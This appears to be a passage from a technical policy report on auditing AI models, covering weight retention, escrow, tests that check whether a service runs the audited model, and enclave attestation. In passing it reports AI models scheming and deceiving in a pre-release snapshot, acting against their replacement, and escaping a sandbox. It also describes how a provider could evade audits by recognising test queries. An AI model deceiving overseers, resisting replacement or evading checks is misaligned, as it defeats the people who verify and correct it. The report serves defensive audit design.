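An archive can also be wrong from the start. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models published with checkpoints from throughout their training. It hashed every file before use and required the hashes within a lineage to differ from step to step. The model with 2.8 billion parameters failed this check. A widely copied version of its archive contained the weights of a sibling model trained on the same data with duplicates removed. Comparing the two models using that archive would have shown no difference.

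### What it costs

For years, the list price of ordinary cloud storage has been about $23 per terabyte per month, and that of the slowest archival storage, which takes hours to read back, has been about $1. The table applies these prices to a model with one trillion parameters. The last two rows add the optimiser's two extra numbers per weight, which training programs often store at four bytes each instead of two.

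| What the developer keeps | Size | Ordinary storage, per year | Archival storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1's weights | 2 TB | $552 | $24 |
| Weights of 100 checkpoints | 200 TB | $55,200 | $2,400 |
| The same, with optimiser state at two bytes per number | 600 TB | $165,600 | $7,200 |
| The same, with optimiser state at four bytes per number | 1,000 TB | $276,000 | $12,000 |

Three copies in different places would triple each figure. Even so, the cost of keeping released models is trivial for a company that can train one of this size, and would be even if storage prices rose tenfold. The cost becomes noticeable only if the developer keeps every checkpoint. A run that saved a full checkpoint every hour for four months would produce about 29,000 terabytes, which would cost about $8 million a year to keep in ordinary storage. Developers therefore have to choose which intermediate checkpoints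 to keep, and that choice matters to auditors.

Keeping a model running costs far more than storing its file. M1 would barely fit in the memory of a server with eight chips of 288 gigabytes each. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that server costs about $210,000 a year, even if nobody sends it a prompt. An auditor who needed M1 for a week would spend about $4,000. So a developer can sensibly retire a model from public service and still restore it for an audit.

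### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost first step.

Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping past models. In tests, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when facing replacement with no other recourse. Some users value particular old models. Researchers still have much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. Most speculatively, the models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. The third reason is closest to an auditor's, although Anthropic does not mention outsiders checking its account of a release.

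Under a promise like this, M1 would exist in September, but an auditor would have no right to use it. Anthropic alone decides which internal use is significant. It did not commit to keeping intermediate checkpoints, publishing hashes or placing a copy with anyone else. It wants to be able to make old models available again, but did not mention the tokenizers and serving software it would need for that. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz notes the risk of making the weights' survival depend on one company, and suggests a commitment that others would take them over if Anthropic ceased to exist.

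Anthropic has since gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to programmers (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). That access is enough for an outsider to compare answers. Anthropic did not promise the same for its other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

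OpenAI's published policy covers customers' access to its models but not what happens to the weights. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT did not cover what happens to the weights either.

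In a 2025 social media post quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The remark was informal, covered only one model, and did not bind the company. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them. As of October, OpenAI had not responded, according to 量子位.

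Publishing the weights also preserves them, since a developer can't recall the copies. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* points out that xAI has done this with Grok-1 and Grok-2.5. This is excellent for auditors, but it also permanently gives the model to people who would strip out its safeguards.

### What the law requires

The retention duties in the EU, California and New York cover documents. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must complete a form describing each model's architecture, size, uses and training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must keep the form for at least ten years after the model's release. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI code* adds that they must also keep earlier versions of the form. In 2036, regulators could still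 read how the developer trained M1, even if it had deleted the model in 2026.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) has the same rule and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws address securing model weights against theft and tampering, but neither requires developers to keep the weights.

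New York's first version of the act came closer to what an auditor needs. According to the National Law Review, it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. But without a requirement to keep the model, the third party might not have had access to it to repeat the tests.

The two state laws offer an indirect way to make a retention promise binding. Both require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer wrote a retention commitment into its framework, as part of how it lets outsiders assess catastrophic risk, the state could enforce it. But a developer may change its framework and has 30 days to publish the change, so it could apparently drop the commitment and delete M1 before announcing either.

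### A commitment that would serve an auditor

For the auditor of M2, a useful commitment would settle these points by the day M1 is released:

1. **Checkpoints.** The developer keeps every version it releases or uses widely inside the company, with the software and settings needed to run it. It also keeps the checkpoints at the start and end of each training stage between releases, and a sample of those in between with their optimiser state.
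2. **Hashes.** It computes a hash of each checkpoint on the day it creates the file and publishes one combined hash for the day. Outsiders then learn neither the number of checkpoints nor their names, but can later confirm that any of them is unchanged.
3. **Duration.** It keeps M1 for as long as M1 or any model descended from it is in use, plus five years. A fixed ten years would be simpler, but might run out while the case for a later model still rested on a chain of comparisons going back to M1.
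4. **Holder.** It names who has each copy, and what happens to the copies if the company is sold or fails.
5. **Notice.** It announces any deletion six months ahead, the notice that OpenAI gives customers before shutting off a generally available model. Auditors can use that time to run comparisons.
6. **Use.** It states who may ask for M1 to be restored and on whose machines it will run. Once a year, it restores one old model and checks the logits against those it recorded at release.

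The yearly restoration matters because a file can pass every hash check even when no machine is left that can run its software. Anthropic's pledge covers part of the first point and differs on the third. Adopting the other terms would require little of a developer beyond chip time to run the restored model and giving up the freedom to delete checkpoints.

### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of M1 and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow protects the auditor if the developer goes bankrupt, deletes M1 or refuses to hand it over. An auditor can already detect a doctored M1 by checking it against the hash published in March, so escrow isn't needed for that.

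The obvious objection is that each extra copy is another one to steal. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance per year of taking M1 from the developer and a 3% chance of taking it from a less well-defended archive, and that the two are independent. Over ten years, the chance of a theft is

developer alone: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

developer and archive: 1 − (0.99 × 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 33%

These rates are invented, but an archive would struggle to match a leading developer's defences, and the developers are not satisfied with theirs. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. The small size of the file is another problem, because a person can carry all of M1 out of a building on one hard drive.

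Encryption answers much of this objection. The archive would hold only a scrambled file, and the developer would divide the key K among five parties, for example itself, the auditor, a regulator, a university and a law firm. A standard technique, Shamir's secret sharing, picks random numbers a and b and computes

f(x) = K + ax + bx²

using remainders after division by a large prime. The five parties receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of them can work out the curve and therefore K, while any two learn nothing about it. A thief would have to steal the file and three shares.

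If any three of the five shares are enough to recover M1, the auditor can still do so after the developer goes bankrupt, but three dishonest share-holders with access to the file could also steal it. Requiring the developer's share would make theft harder, but the developer could then block an audit by losing its share.

Encryption also lets the developer cheat, because the archive has no way to check whether the encrypted file contains M1 or random numbers. To prevent this, the auditor would have to attend the deposit, check the weights' hash against the March root and watch the encryption. The audit exposes M1 again, because the model has to be decrypted to run. While the developer exists, it therefore makes sense to run the audit on the developer's own machines.

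Depositing M1 only after it retires can reduce the risk further. While customers are using M1, the developer needs the file and is unlikely to delete it, and a retired model is less attractive to thieves. On those terms, escrow looks worthwhile for released models. It is harder to justify for intermediate checkpoints, some of which predate the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy of M2 from July, able to write cyberattacks and not yet trained to refuse, could do more damage than either released model.

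## Whether the audited model is the one in use

Even if the auditor has genuine, intact copies of M1 and M2 and compares them well, whether the findings apply to the service people use depends on what "the same model" means. The phrase has at least four reasonable meanings.

### Four senses of "the same model"

1. The same file: every weight has the same value, so the deployed file and the audited file have the same hash.
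2. The same computation: given the same complete input, the service produces the same logits as the audited model, apart from rounding noise.
3. The same distribution of answers: for every prompt a user might send, each possible answer is as likely from the service as from the audited model.
4. The same system: the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing rules and sampling settings all match.

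Using the same weights file does not guarantee the same computation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. Checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed the problem, which went undetected for weeks even though it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak.

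An auditor also cannot insist that two computations agree exactly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services that host two small open models, each set to pick the most likely token every time. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. One cause is that a chip processes many customers' requests together, and the mix slightly changes the rounding in each.

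The table applies the four meanings to cases that could arise after an audit of M2.

| What the company runs | Same file as M2? | Same computation? | Same distribution of answers? | Same system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 compressed to fewer bits | No | No | Close | No |
| M2 with a small fine-tune for one customer | No | No | No | No |
| A router that sends some queries to a cheaper model | Yes, for queries that reach M2 | Yes, for queries that reach M2 | No | No |
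| M2 with a changed system prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| M2 after a silent update to its weights | No | No | No | No |
| A stronger version, used only inside the company | No | No | No | No |

Compression is the hardest case to judge. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B, which scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, with a version compressed to eight bits per weight, which scored 77.8%. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' text from the originals', and these did no better than chance. An audit finding that M2 gives shorter answers would almost certainly hold for a compressed M2, but a finding that M2 has no new rare behaviour might not, because rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

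Fine-tuning a model for one customer's task can also change its behavior on other tasks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on programming examples, then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their statistical test could often distinguish it from the original after only 42 training steps. LoRA fine-tuning is harder to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a small model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

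With a router, users receive a mixture. If q(x) is the chance that the router sends prompt x to the cheaper model, then

P(answer | x) = (1 − q(x)) × P_M2(answer | x) + q(x) × P_cheaper(answer | x)

Routing can be open and sensible, as when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. But an audit of M2 alone gives no evidence about the second term, and q can depend on the subject of the prompt. If the router sends every medical question to the cheaper model, an auditor who tested M2 on medical questions did not test the model that answers them for users.

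Three times in 2025, the version of Grok that people use on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

### Which conclusion needs which sense

An auditor who subtracts M1's weights from M2's learns about those exact files. To apply the result to a service, the auditor needs evidence that the service runs the audited file and computes with it correctly. Similar answers from the service and the audited file are not enough, because a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, or an ability to write cyberattacks that later training has hidden, may not show in the answers to any prompt the auditor thinks to send.

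Checking the developer's listed changes requires a less exact match between the audited model and the one in use. "M2 refuses fewer harmless medical questions" is a claim about a distribution of answers, so it carries over to any service with nearly the same distribution, including one that runs a compressed version of M2. The auditor still has to measure refusals with the settings that users get, because a filter that blocks medical questions before they reach M2 would make the claim true of the model but false of the product.

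Whether M2 is safe to release depends on the whole system. An auditor who tests M2 without web access has not tested a product in which M2 can browse and run code. A conclusion about the company's internal use requires testing the system that its staff and AI agents use, which may have other tools, weaker filters and a different model.

### Where the audited and the deployed model have differed

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported a score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The version tested ranked second. Meta's announcement described it as an experimental chat version, and it was not the model whose weights Meta had released. After critics pointed this out, LMArena added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

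Evaluations of pre-release snapshots have the same weakness. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model also used less computation.

A snapshot can also behave worse than the released model. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and said the problem was largely gone from the released version. Apollo's finding was useful because Anthropic received it before the release, but it could have misled anyone who applied it to the released model.

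Brundage and colleagues class such mistakes as abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are accurate for what it examined but miss what matters. One kind is "portfolio blindness", or auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. The systems left out may include weights copied to a customer's own data centre and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The audit of M2 would be an example if the company's engineers had already moved to a stronger successor. The models that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in 2026 were internal, so an audit of only the public products would not have covered them.

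The other kind that bears on M2 is configuration drift, or changes to what surrounds the model. These can be as small as a looser filter threshold, or routing rules that differ by time of day or for some users. The error can also exist from the start, if the auditor tests a staging configuration (a copy of the product used for testing before release) and nobody checks that it matches the live product.

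Mismatches are common where one company serves another's model. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 "shadow APIs", resellers that pass customers' requests to well-known models. It compared each service's answers with a record from the model the service claimed to offer, using questions at the edge of what that model reliably knows. Seven services were inconsistent with their records, and most of the inconsistencies were in services that claimed to sell expensive Claude models. Resellers can save money by substituting a cheaper model, a motive that M2's developer may lack, so these results don't show how often developers' own services differ from the models they name.

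### The two-sample test

An outsider who can only send prompts to a service can still test whether it behaves like a particular model. The basic interface test comes from Gao and colleagues. For M2 it would work as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used random 100-character fragments of Wikipedia in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of M2 and ten from the public service, with the same settings and a limit of 50 tokens.
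3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Average these counts within each set of answers and across the two sets, and compute

   D = (average within the trusted set) + (average within the service's set) − 2 × (average across the sets)

5. Pool all 500 answers, deal them at random into two sets, and compute D again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
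6. Report a difference if the real D is larger than 95% of the random ones.

If the service runs M2, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do, and D is close to zero. If instead two answers from the same set agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different sets at only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Dealing the answers into two sets at random would seldom produce a D that large. The last step also sets the rate of false alarms at about 5%.

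Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. Across several kinds of compression and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that some providers add to text), median power was 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. It was much lower when the only difference was running a model at two bytes per weight instead of four. When the service had substituted a different model, power was 100% except between some closely related models, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, where it was about 75%.

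The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They passed a service if its answers matched those produced by Meta's weights at either four or two bytes per weight. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. One Perplexity service's answers differed from those of the Llama model it claimed to serve as much as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's services passed. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, and according to the paper, no provider learned of the results before publication. Auditing one service cost less than a dollar.

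A failed test does not show why it failed. The provider may have compressed the weights, set the sampling options incorrectly or loaded another model. The cause hardly matters to a customer, who gets different answers from the ones promised either way, but the auditor of M2 needs to know it to decide whether the findings about the weights still apply.

### Harder cases and stronger tests

Cai and colleagues tried the same test against a provider that substitutes a compressed model for only some answers. They mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from its compressed eight-bit version. When one answer in five came from the compressed version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version,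 a much worse result than Gao and colleagues reported.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the service each question once. The auditor answers the same question 100 times with a trusted copy, scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answers are equally likely to land at any rank. If they pile up at one end over many questions, the service is running something else. The test outperformed the two-sample test at the same number of queries and was better at detecting mixtures.

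Honest providers choose different temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), limits on unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, which makes both tests less reliable. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the two-sample and rank tests to tolerate this variety. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test detected a service that answered 10% of them with another model.

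Their own test relies on the observation that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model makes a few answers very strange. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and computes

z = Σ (surprise of each token − expected surprise at that point) / √(Σ variance of the surprise)

where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The auditor then picks the one temperature at which the z-scores for the whole batch balance out to zero, which absorbs the provider's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and compares the count with a limit set by simulating 16 to 19 honest configurations.

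On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected a model from another family nearly every time. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model at the same size, and M1 is that kind of predecessor to M2. The table gives the chance of detecting such a substitute when one provider used it for a share of the answers that should have come from Qwen3.8-27B.

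| Share of answers from the previous release | 200 short answers | 400 short answers | 200 longer answers | 400 longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 73% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

When a developer substituted its own previous release and the answers were long, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time at any of these rates. So a developer that secretly answered a tenth of M2's traffic with M1 might well pass.

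Every such test also depends on a decision about what counts as the same model. Mei and colleagues included some compressed versions among their honest configurations, and services that used four-bit weights generally passed when answers were short. A service that added its own system prompt failed between 79% and 99% of the time. An auditor who thinks four-bit compression could affect safety would have to count four-bit versions as different models and recalibrate the test.

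### Watching for later changes

Other tests compare a service with its own past, which suits the silent update. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and request one token of output together with the log-probabilities (logarithms of probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times, because the values fluctuate, and average each token's values. Later they do the same again and compute

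S = average over tokens of | earlier average − later average |

A random reshuffling like the one in the two-sample test shows whether S is too large to be due to chance. The method detected models that had received a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

The prompt "x" can reveal an update that has nothing to do with it because fine-tuning and compression adjust nearly all the weights, which changes the output probabilities for every prompt at least slightly. A change to a length setting that only makes answers stop sooner could leave the first token's probabilities unchanged, and a router that never sends "x" to the cheaper model certainly would.

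The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none at the 19 OpenAI services. Nobody could confirm most of the 37. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. B3IT, a 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero the service should always pick the most likely token, but on these prompts rounding noise makes it switch between the two. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, so the switching stops.

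To find prompts whose answers vary, a program sends many one-token inputs three times each and keeps those that gave different answers. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a record, and three times each at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The probability of this on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

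Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes at eight of 53 services. One had a public explanation. According to its changelog, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Such a test would give the auditor of M2 a cheap way to detect changes, but somebody would then have to find out whether the developer had changed the weights or only the servers. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring for fast-changing parts of a system like these, and reviews after major events such as a release.

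### One prompt in a million

All these tests sample a few prompts and draw a conclusion about the rest. That is reasonable for a change that affects everything slightly. Suppose instead that the service and the audited M2 behave identically except on one prompt in a million, for instance because a routing rule sends a narrow class of questions elsewhere. The chance that n random prompts include none of the affected ones is

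(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000

The 200 requests that Mei and colleagues use have a 0.02% chance of including one. If an auditor tries 200 prompts and finds no difference, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of prompts would produce a difference, and even that assumes the auditor would notice every difference.

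Three million prompts are affordable. At the highest price that Mei and colleagues paid, they would cost about $2,300, plus up to 2,000 hours on one graphics chip. But noise would hide the three or so answers that came from the other model. If z-scores follow a normal distribution, about one answer in 740 from the claimed model scores above 3 by chance, which is about 4,000 in three million.

If one prompt in a million is affected, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive 100 affected prompts daily. If only prompts containing a secret phrase are affected, an auditor's random prompts almost certainly won't include it, however many the auditor sends. To cover prompts that nobody has tried, the auditor needs evidence that the service runs the audited file with the audited routing rules.

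### The trusted copy or record

No interface test can identify M2 from the service's answers alone. Each one compares those answers with something the auditor already trusts.

| Test | What the auditor must already have | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the audited model to the same prompts | Text |
| Zhu and colleagues | A copy of the audited model to run | Text |
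| Mei and colleagues | A copy of the audited model to run | Text |
| *KBF* | A record of the audited model's factual answers | Text |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier log-probabilities for the same prompt | Log-probabilities |
| B3IT | Earlier answers to the same tied prompts | Text |

An auditor can download an open model's weights, but M2's weights are secret, so the auditor would have to make the record during the audit, from the file whose hash appears in the report. A record made from an interface that the developer has labelled M2 would show only that two of the developer's interfaces agree. A record that begins on release day can show that the public service has changed since then, but not that it ever ran M2.

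Making a record takes little compute, since one set for the two-sample test contains 250 answers of up to 50 tokens. The auditor should make many sets, because the developer sees any prompts sent to the service and could recognise them next time. When the sets run out, somebody has to restore the audited M2 to make more. The auditor should also record the settings. If the auditor sampled with no system prompt and the public service adds one, the test will detect a difference that the weights did not cause.

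*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a more cooperative arrangement. An auditor with trusted access to a set of models prepares secret checking material for each one in a single session. Later, the auditor needs only the name of the model the provider claims to be serving and a short summary from the provider. But the method defines a model's identity mainly by its family and number of parameters. By that definition, M1 and M2 are the same model, since both have a trillion parameters, and a test that only confirmed this would not tell their auditor which one is in use.

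A cooperative developer could also reveal the random seed that the service used to pick each token. The auditor could then compare each token with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same seed. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such checks from tests of whether answers have the right distribution. Using seeds brings the auditor closer to checking the computation itself.

### If the provider recognises the test

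Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could pass any test with known prompts. A program compares each incoming request with a list of likely audit questions. It sends matching requests to the genuine model, or returns a stored answer, and sends all other requests to the substitute. If the program recognises every audit question, the auditor's results will be perfect whichever model users receive.

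Many interface tests are easy to recognise, such as those that send the same fragment of Wikipedia ten times or request one token after the letter "x" every hour. Zhu and colleagues therefore use questions that resemble ordinary users' and ask each one only once. An auditor can also spread the queries over many customer accounts and times of day.

A provider can hide substantial use of M1 without recognizing every audit query. Suppose it answers a quarter of its traffic with M1 and spots 90% of the auditor's queries. Then only 2.5% of the auditor's answers come from M1, or five in 200. In Mei and colleagues' test of short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven strange answers in 200, so these five could not trigger an alarm unless chance variation added more. Without recognition, M1 would have supplied about 50 of the 200.

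Chauvin and colleagues argued in 2025 that treating test queries specially risks inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is a reason to expect honest behaviour from a company with a lot to lose, but the auditor cannot measure the strength of this deterrent. Interface tests are therefore best at catching honest mistakes, such as the wrong checkpoint on a server, an update that nobody told the auditor about, or misconfigured machines. Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, which calls for checks of this kind, assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

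Cai and colleagues found no software-only way to check which model is in use that works reliably and in general against a determined provider. They think the most promising approach is hardware that attests to which model it has loaded, although providers would have to install it and agree to let outsiders check.

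## Proving by hardware or cryptography which model is running

A developer that recognises an auditor's test questions can pass any interface test. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, also carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. Stronger evidence could come from the chips that run M2, a mathematical proof about a particular reply, or running old queries again. Each method needs a fixed value to check against, such as the hash of M2's weights in the audit report.

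### How an enclave identifies a model

An enclave isolates a program from everything else on the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that neither the operating system nor the machine's owner holds. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check which software an enclave has started. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that joins an enclave on an Intel processor to several of Nvidia's graphics chips and encrypts all the links between them. On such a server, M2 would load as follows:

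1. The processor starts a virtual machine inside the enclave and hashes its initial software and settings. The result is called the measurement.
2. Each graphics chip starts in a confidential mode and signs a report on its own state. Software compares the report with reference values for a chip in the expected state, which *EnclaveX* (2026) calls golden measurements.
3. The software in the enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the person checking has just sent.
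4. The developer checks this report and sends M2's weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The software decrypts the weights, computes their Merkle root and asks the processor to sign a second report that includes the root.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever receives a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the random number must be the one just sent. Without the random number, a provider could replay an old report from a day when the machine ran the right software. For M2, the root must also equal the one in the audit report.

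The processor measures only the software, because the two terabytes of weights load after launch. The root is therefore only as reliable as the program that computes it, so somebody has to read that program. If the developer publishes the source code and build instructions, anyone can rebuild the software and check whether the measurement matches. If the developer keeps its serving software secret, the auditor could read it in confidence and publish the measurement, but everyone else would have to rely on the auditor's reading.

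Until recently, an enclave could not hold a model of M2's size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) identified the main limitation as Nvidia's enclaves covering only one graphics chip at a time. With encrypted links between the chips, one enclave can now cover a whole server. M2, like M1, would just fit on an eight-chip server, with about 300 gigabytes to spare for users' conversations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from using an enclave below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

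### One query to M2

Suppose the developer runs M2 this way and a user asks it about a drug interaction. The table follows the query.

| Step | What the user can verify | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's app requests a report from the server | A genuine enclave started the software named in the audit report | The chip maker's keys are safe, and the software does what the auditor thinks it does |
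| The app encrypts the question with the enclave's public key | Nobody outside the enclave can read or change it on the way | The app itself |
| The software adds the system prompt and applies filters | They match the audited versions, if the measurement covers them | Any filter that runs on another machine |
| The enclave runs M2 | The weights have the audited root | The serving software has no bugs that spoil the answers |
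| M2 searches the web | Nothing | The search results |
| The enclave signs the reply | The reply came from this enclave, in answer to this question | Nothing further |

Encryption also prevents a router outside the enclave from reading the question, so the router can't send medical questions to a cheaper model. It could still redirect users by account or time of day, but the app would detect this because the cheaper model's server could not produce a report with M2's root.

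Most people, though, reach a model through the developer's own website or app, so the program that checks the report comes from the company whose honesty is in question. An independent app could check the report instead if the developer lets outside software connect directly to the enclave.

A correct report does not guarantee correct answers, because every check in the table still succeeds if a bug in the audited software degrades M2's replies. The report also describes the software only as it was at launch, so the auditor has to make sure the software cannot later download new instructions without recording them.

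### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined enclaves with a safety test, so that a user can confirm that a reply came from a model that had taken the test. The protocol has three steps:

1. In the preparation step, the developer sends an encrypted model M to an enclave, which compresses it into a smaller version, M_q. The enclave hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the second came from the first.
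2. In the audit step, the developer sends M_q to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the test program and test data, also encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that the model's code cannot interfere with the measurements. It then publishes one overall result, R, in a signed statement that also names the hashes of the model, program and data.
3. In the inference step, a new enclave downloads the earlier statements from a public log and loads the model, stopping if the hash does not match. It then answers users' encrypted prompts. With each reply comes a signed statement linking the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and R.

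The preparation step would help if M2's developer served a compressed copy of the model, because outsiders often can't recreate such a copy from the original. An enclave that does the compressing can certify that the copy was made from the original without revealing either file.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per weight and sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests: summarising news articles, answering general-knowledge questions and responding to toxic or manipulative messages. For comparison, they ran the same model at 16 bits per weight on an Nvidia L40S graphics chip.

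| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same processor work without an enclave | L40S graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same work without one, mainly because it required a larger rented machine, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio between the processor without an enclave and the graphics chip. Most of the overhead came from using a processor instead of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave on a graphics chip might reduce the overhead to five times, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports far lower figures.

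A user of such a service can verify that the reply came from a model with a particular hash and that a model with that hash scored R on a particular test. The user can also keep the signed statement and later show a regulator what the audited model said. The protocol does not show that the test was a good one. If the developer serves the full model M, the score still applies only to M_q. The prototype's compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the full one, partly because it ran with a shorter context. A gap that large would be unacceptable in an audit of M2, since compression might change the model more than the summer's training did.

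### Loading M1 and M2 together

The published protocol produces one score for one model. A comparison audit would need two models and a richer result:

1. The enclave starts and publishes its key in the log before anyone sends it a model. If the developer abandons a run because the findings look bad, the log shows a start without a result.
2. The developer encrypts M1 and M2 and sends both. The enclave computes their roots and stops unless M1's root is the one published in March.
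3. The auditor sends the comparison program and its texts.
4. The enclave runs the comparison and publishes a signed statement containing both roots, the hashes of the program and texts, and the findings.
5. Enclaves that serve M2 to the public load this statement and attach it to their replies.

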